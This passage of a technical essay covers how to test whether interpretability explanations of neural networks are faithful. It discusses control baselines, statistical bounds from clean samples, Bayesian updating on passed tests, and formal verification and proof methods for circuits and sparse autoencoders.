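The easiest control is a simple surrogate, such as a small decision tree fitted to the audit data or a rule that always gives the same answer. If the model refuses 95% of the test requests, a rule that always predicts refusal agrees with it 95% of the time, so an explanation with the same score does no better than that rule. If a simple surrogate agrees with the model as often after a shift as before it, the shift was probably too mild to expose a spurious summary.

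Scoring a random explanation of equal size tests the scoring procedure. For a circuit, this could be a random set of equally many connections, and for a text, an equally long account of some unrelated behavior. Kumar and Ahuja ran such a check on an older measure, which trains a small network to turn an explanation's concepts back into the classifier's activations. In one version of the measure, the perfect explanation matched the classifier's top answer 9% of the time and a completely random one matched it 97.6% of the time. The small network has about a million parameters, so it can probably produce good predictions from almost any concepts. Text explanations have a similar problem when a capable reader can predict the model's answer from the prompt alone, because the random text will then score about as well as the real one.

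*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running the whole explanation method on a copy of the network with random weights. In the paper's example, a simple probe on a randomized language model still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success, although the model had learned nothing. If a method explains the random copy as well as the trained network, its score on the trained network is poor evidence that it found something the network learned. The paper calls this test a low bar, since an explanation can score better on the trained network than on the random copy and still be wrong.

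The tester should also measure agreement on a second sample from the original distribution, to see how much it varies by chance. If the true agreement is 95% and each sample has 200 inputs, two samples can differ by as much as four percentage points by chance, so a fall from 95% to 92% under shift would be weak evidence of a real change. With 2,000 inputs in each sample, chance differences rarely exceed about 1.4 points, so the same fall would probably be real. If the model samples its responses, the tester should also run each prompt several times. When a model refuses a borderline request in 90% of runs, even a perfect explanation that predicts the more likely response will be wrong in the other 10%.

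### What a clean result bounds

Let $d$ be the true rate of disagreement between the explanation and the model on the test distribution. The chance of finding no disagreements in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 inputs, this is about 1%. A single disagreement among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

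The bound applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. Suppose an explanation is right about every English request and wrong about every Welsh one, and 0.5% of the test distribution is in Welsh. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no Welsh. The tester would then see no disagreements and correctly conclude that the disagreement rate is below 1%. But in a deployment where half the requests are in Welsh, the rate would be 50%. To apply the bound to a deployment, the tester needs to know how much its distribution differs from the test distribution. For example, if no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, a rate of at most 1% in the test means a rate of at most 10% in deployment.

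The inputs also have to be independent. If a tester makes 300 prompts by filling in 30 templates ten times each, and the model treats every version of a template alike, the test has only 30 independent inputs, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Any disagreements will then cluster by template, with the explanation right about every version of one template and wrong about every version of another. A result with no disagreements can't show this clustering, so the tester should count templates from the start.

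### What a pass does to the odds

How much a pass should raise confidence in an explanation depends on how easily a spurious one would have passed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{faithful})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{spurious})}.$$

Suppose an explanation starts with odds of 1 to 3 of being faithful rather than spurious, and that a faithful explanation passes the test with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.3. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which makes them even. A failure is stronger evidence here, because it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, which makes them 1 to 21.

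Against an input-equivalent rival, the ratio is 1, so a pass changes nothing.

The tester can estimate the 0.3 by building spurious explanations and running them through the test. If 6 of 20 pass, 0.3 is a reasonable guess, though real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Estimating the 0.9 requires explanations known to be right, which are mostly available for small networks compiled from known programs.

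Three independent passes would multiply the odds by 27, from 1:3 to 9:1. But if the three shifts are translations into French, Spanish and Italian, a spurious explanation that survives French will probably survive the other two. If it passes each later test 95% of the time, and a faithful explanation does so 98% of the time, the second and third passes together raise the odds by only about 6%, leaving them close to even. The tester can also use the planted explanations to detect this problem, because the same ones will pass all three shifts.

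Once an explanation has been revised to fix its errors on a shifted dataset, a spurious explanation is almost as likely to pass there as a faithful one. Picking the best of several candidates has a similar effect. If ten spurious explanations each have an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one will pass 97% of the time. Much higher agreement on the datasets used for revision than on a new kind of shift is a sign of this problem. It is better to hold back a whole kind of shift until the explanation is final. Holding back a random half of each dataset isn't enough, because both halves contain the same misleading correlations. If the explanation changes after the final test, that kind of shift no longer counts as held back.

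### What each result warrants

The table gives the strongest sentence that a tester could defend after each result.

| Result | Strongest warranted sentence |
|---|---|
| The explanation passes, and the listed rivals and controls fail | "Within its scope, the explanation predicts the model's output on these distributions, with an error rate below the stated bound, and the listed rivals do not." |
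| The explanation fails on inputs within its scope | "The explanation does not hold throughout its stated scope, and these are the inputs on which it is wrong." |
| The explanation passes, but so does a rival | "The model behaves as both explanations predict, and this test gives no reason to prefer either." |
| The explanation passes, but so does a random explanation | "The scoring procedure can't tell this explanation from a random one, so its score is not evidence for it." |
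| The model changes mechanism: interventions support the explanation on the original inputs and a different one on the shifted inputs | "The explanation describes steps the model uses on the original inputs, but the model uses different steps on the shifted ones." |

Agreement in a shift test may fall in the same way whether the explanation was wrong from the start or the model uses different steps on the new inputs, so the tester has to intervene inside the model to tell these cases apart. The model may also change only some of its steps. In the task about objects in boxes, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for neighboring list positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, while circuits for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. This looks more like a gradual change of components than a switch between two separate mechanisms.

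### Sampled tests and mathematical proofs

A sampled test can miss a disagreement on an input it leaves out, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a specified set. If the set is small enough, running the model on every input in it is a proof, but this quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how an explanation of a model can shorten a proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows about 16.8 million possible inputs. According to their explanation, the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. A proof can use this to avoid checking every input separately. For parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the values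 that would lower accuracy most. An error in the explanation can therefore weaken the proved bound but can't make it false.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

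The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The third needs even less computation but loses many more percentage points, because the explanation doesn't fully match the network. Gross and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations allow better bounds for a given length of proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation by how tight the bound is and how short the proof is. These proofs can provide some evidence about internal steps that a shift test can't, because their shortcuts have to follow from the network's actual weights.

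Worst-case assumptions add up from layer to layer, which makes the approach hard to scale. Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a set of features learned from many layers at once. The derivation works in principle, but the accumulated error makes the bound useless for a full model. The bounds are informative only within single layers of small language models.

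Other researchers prove claims about every input in a small region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connected a circuit and its full network to the same input, then used a verification program to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for all inputs near given images. All of the circuits found this way met that standard throughout the region, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of circuits checked only on sampled images, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but finding each one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second by sampling. A circuit fails the standard if its output differs too much from the network's at even one point, so the low percentages don't mean that the sampled circuits usually disagreed with the network near those images.

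For language models, the certified regions are very small. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified which word an attention head attends to most when the numbers representing each word change slightly. The largest changes in their main tests were about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, too small to replace even one word. Earlier researchers had given two heads in GPT-2 Small the same role, detecting repeated names. The first head behaved this way on all 60 unchanged prompts, and the second on 36. When Zhang and colleagues allowed tiny changes, they could certify the behavior on all 60 prompts for the first head but on only one for the second.

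The largest model reported is GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters. The method certified 41.1% of cases on this model, at about 45 minutes per sample. A direct search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may also be stable. The certificates for deeper layers are not full proofs, because they use a sampled estimate of one error term, with a safety margin.

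Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the largest difference between a layer's activations or output and its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, for inputs near a given sentence. They did this for models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, but only one layer at a time, because verification programs can't yet handle the whole model. They built the region of inputs for each layer from the activations of sampled paraphrases. The proof covers everything in that region, but doesn't establish that every paraphrase's activations fall inside it. In GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%.

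These sizes are typical of the wider field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks in which the largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the vision transformers have only two or three layers. Many of the properties to be verified concern small changes to one image. The organizers also had to set rules for borderline counterexamples, since many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the running network when two outputs are nearly tied.

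A third approach estimates a model's average behavior from its weights, without proof or sampling. This could help with rare disagreements, because showing by sampling that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million inputs with no disagreement. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks approximate statistics of the activations from layer to layer. In some tests on networks with four hidden layers, it was more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. The evidence so far comes mainly from simple networks with random weights. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the input distribution, which nobody has for users' requests.
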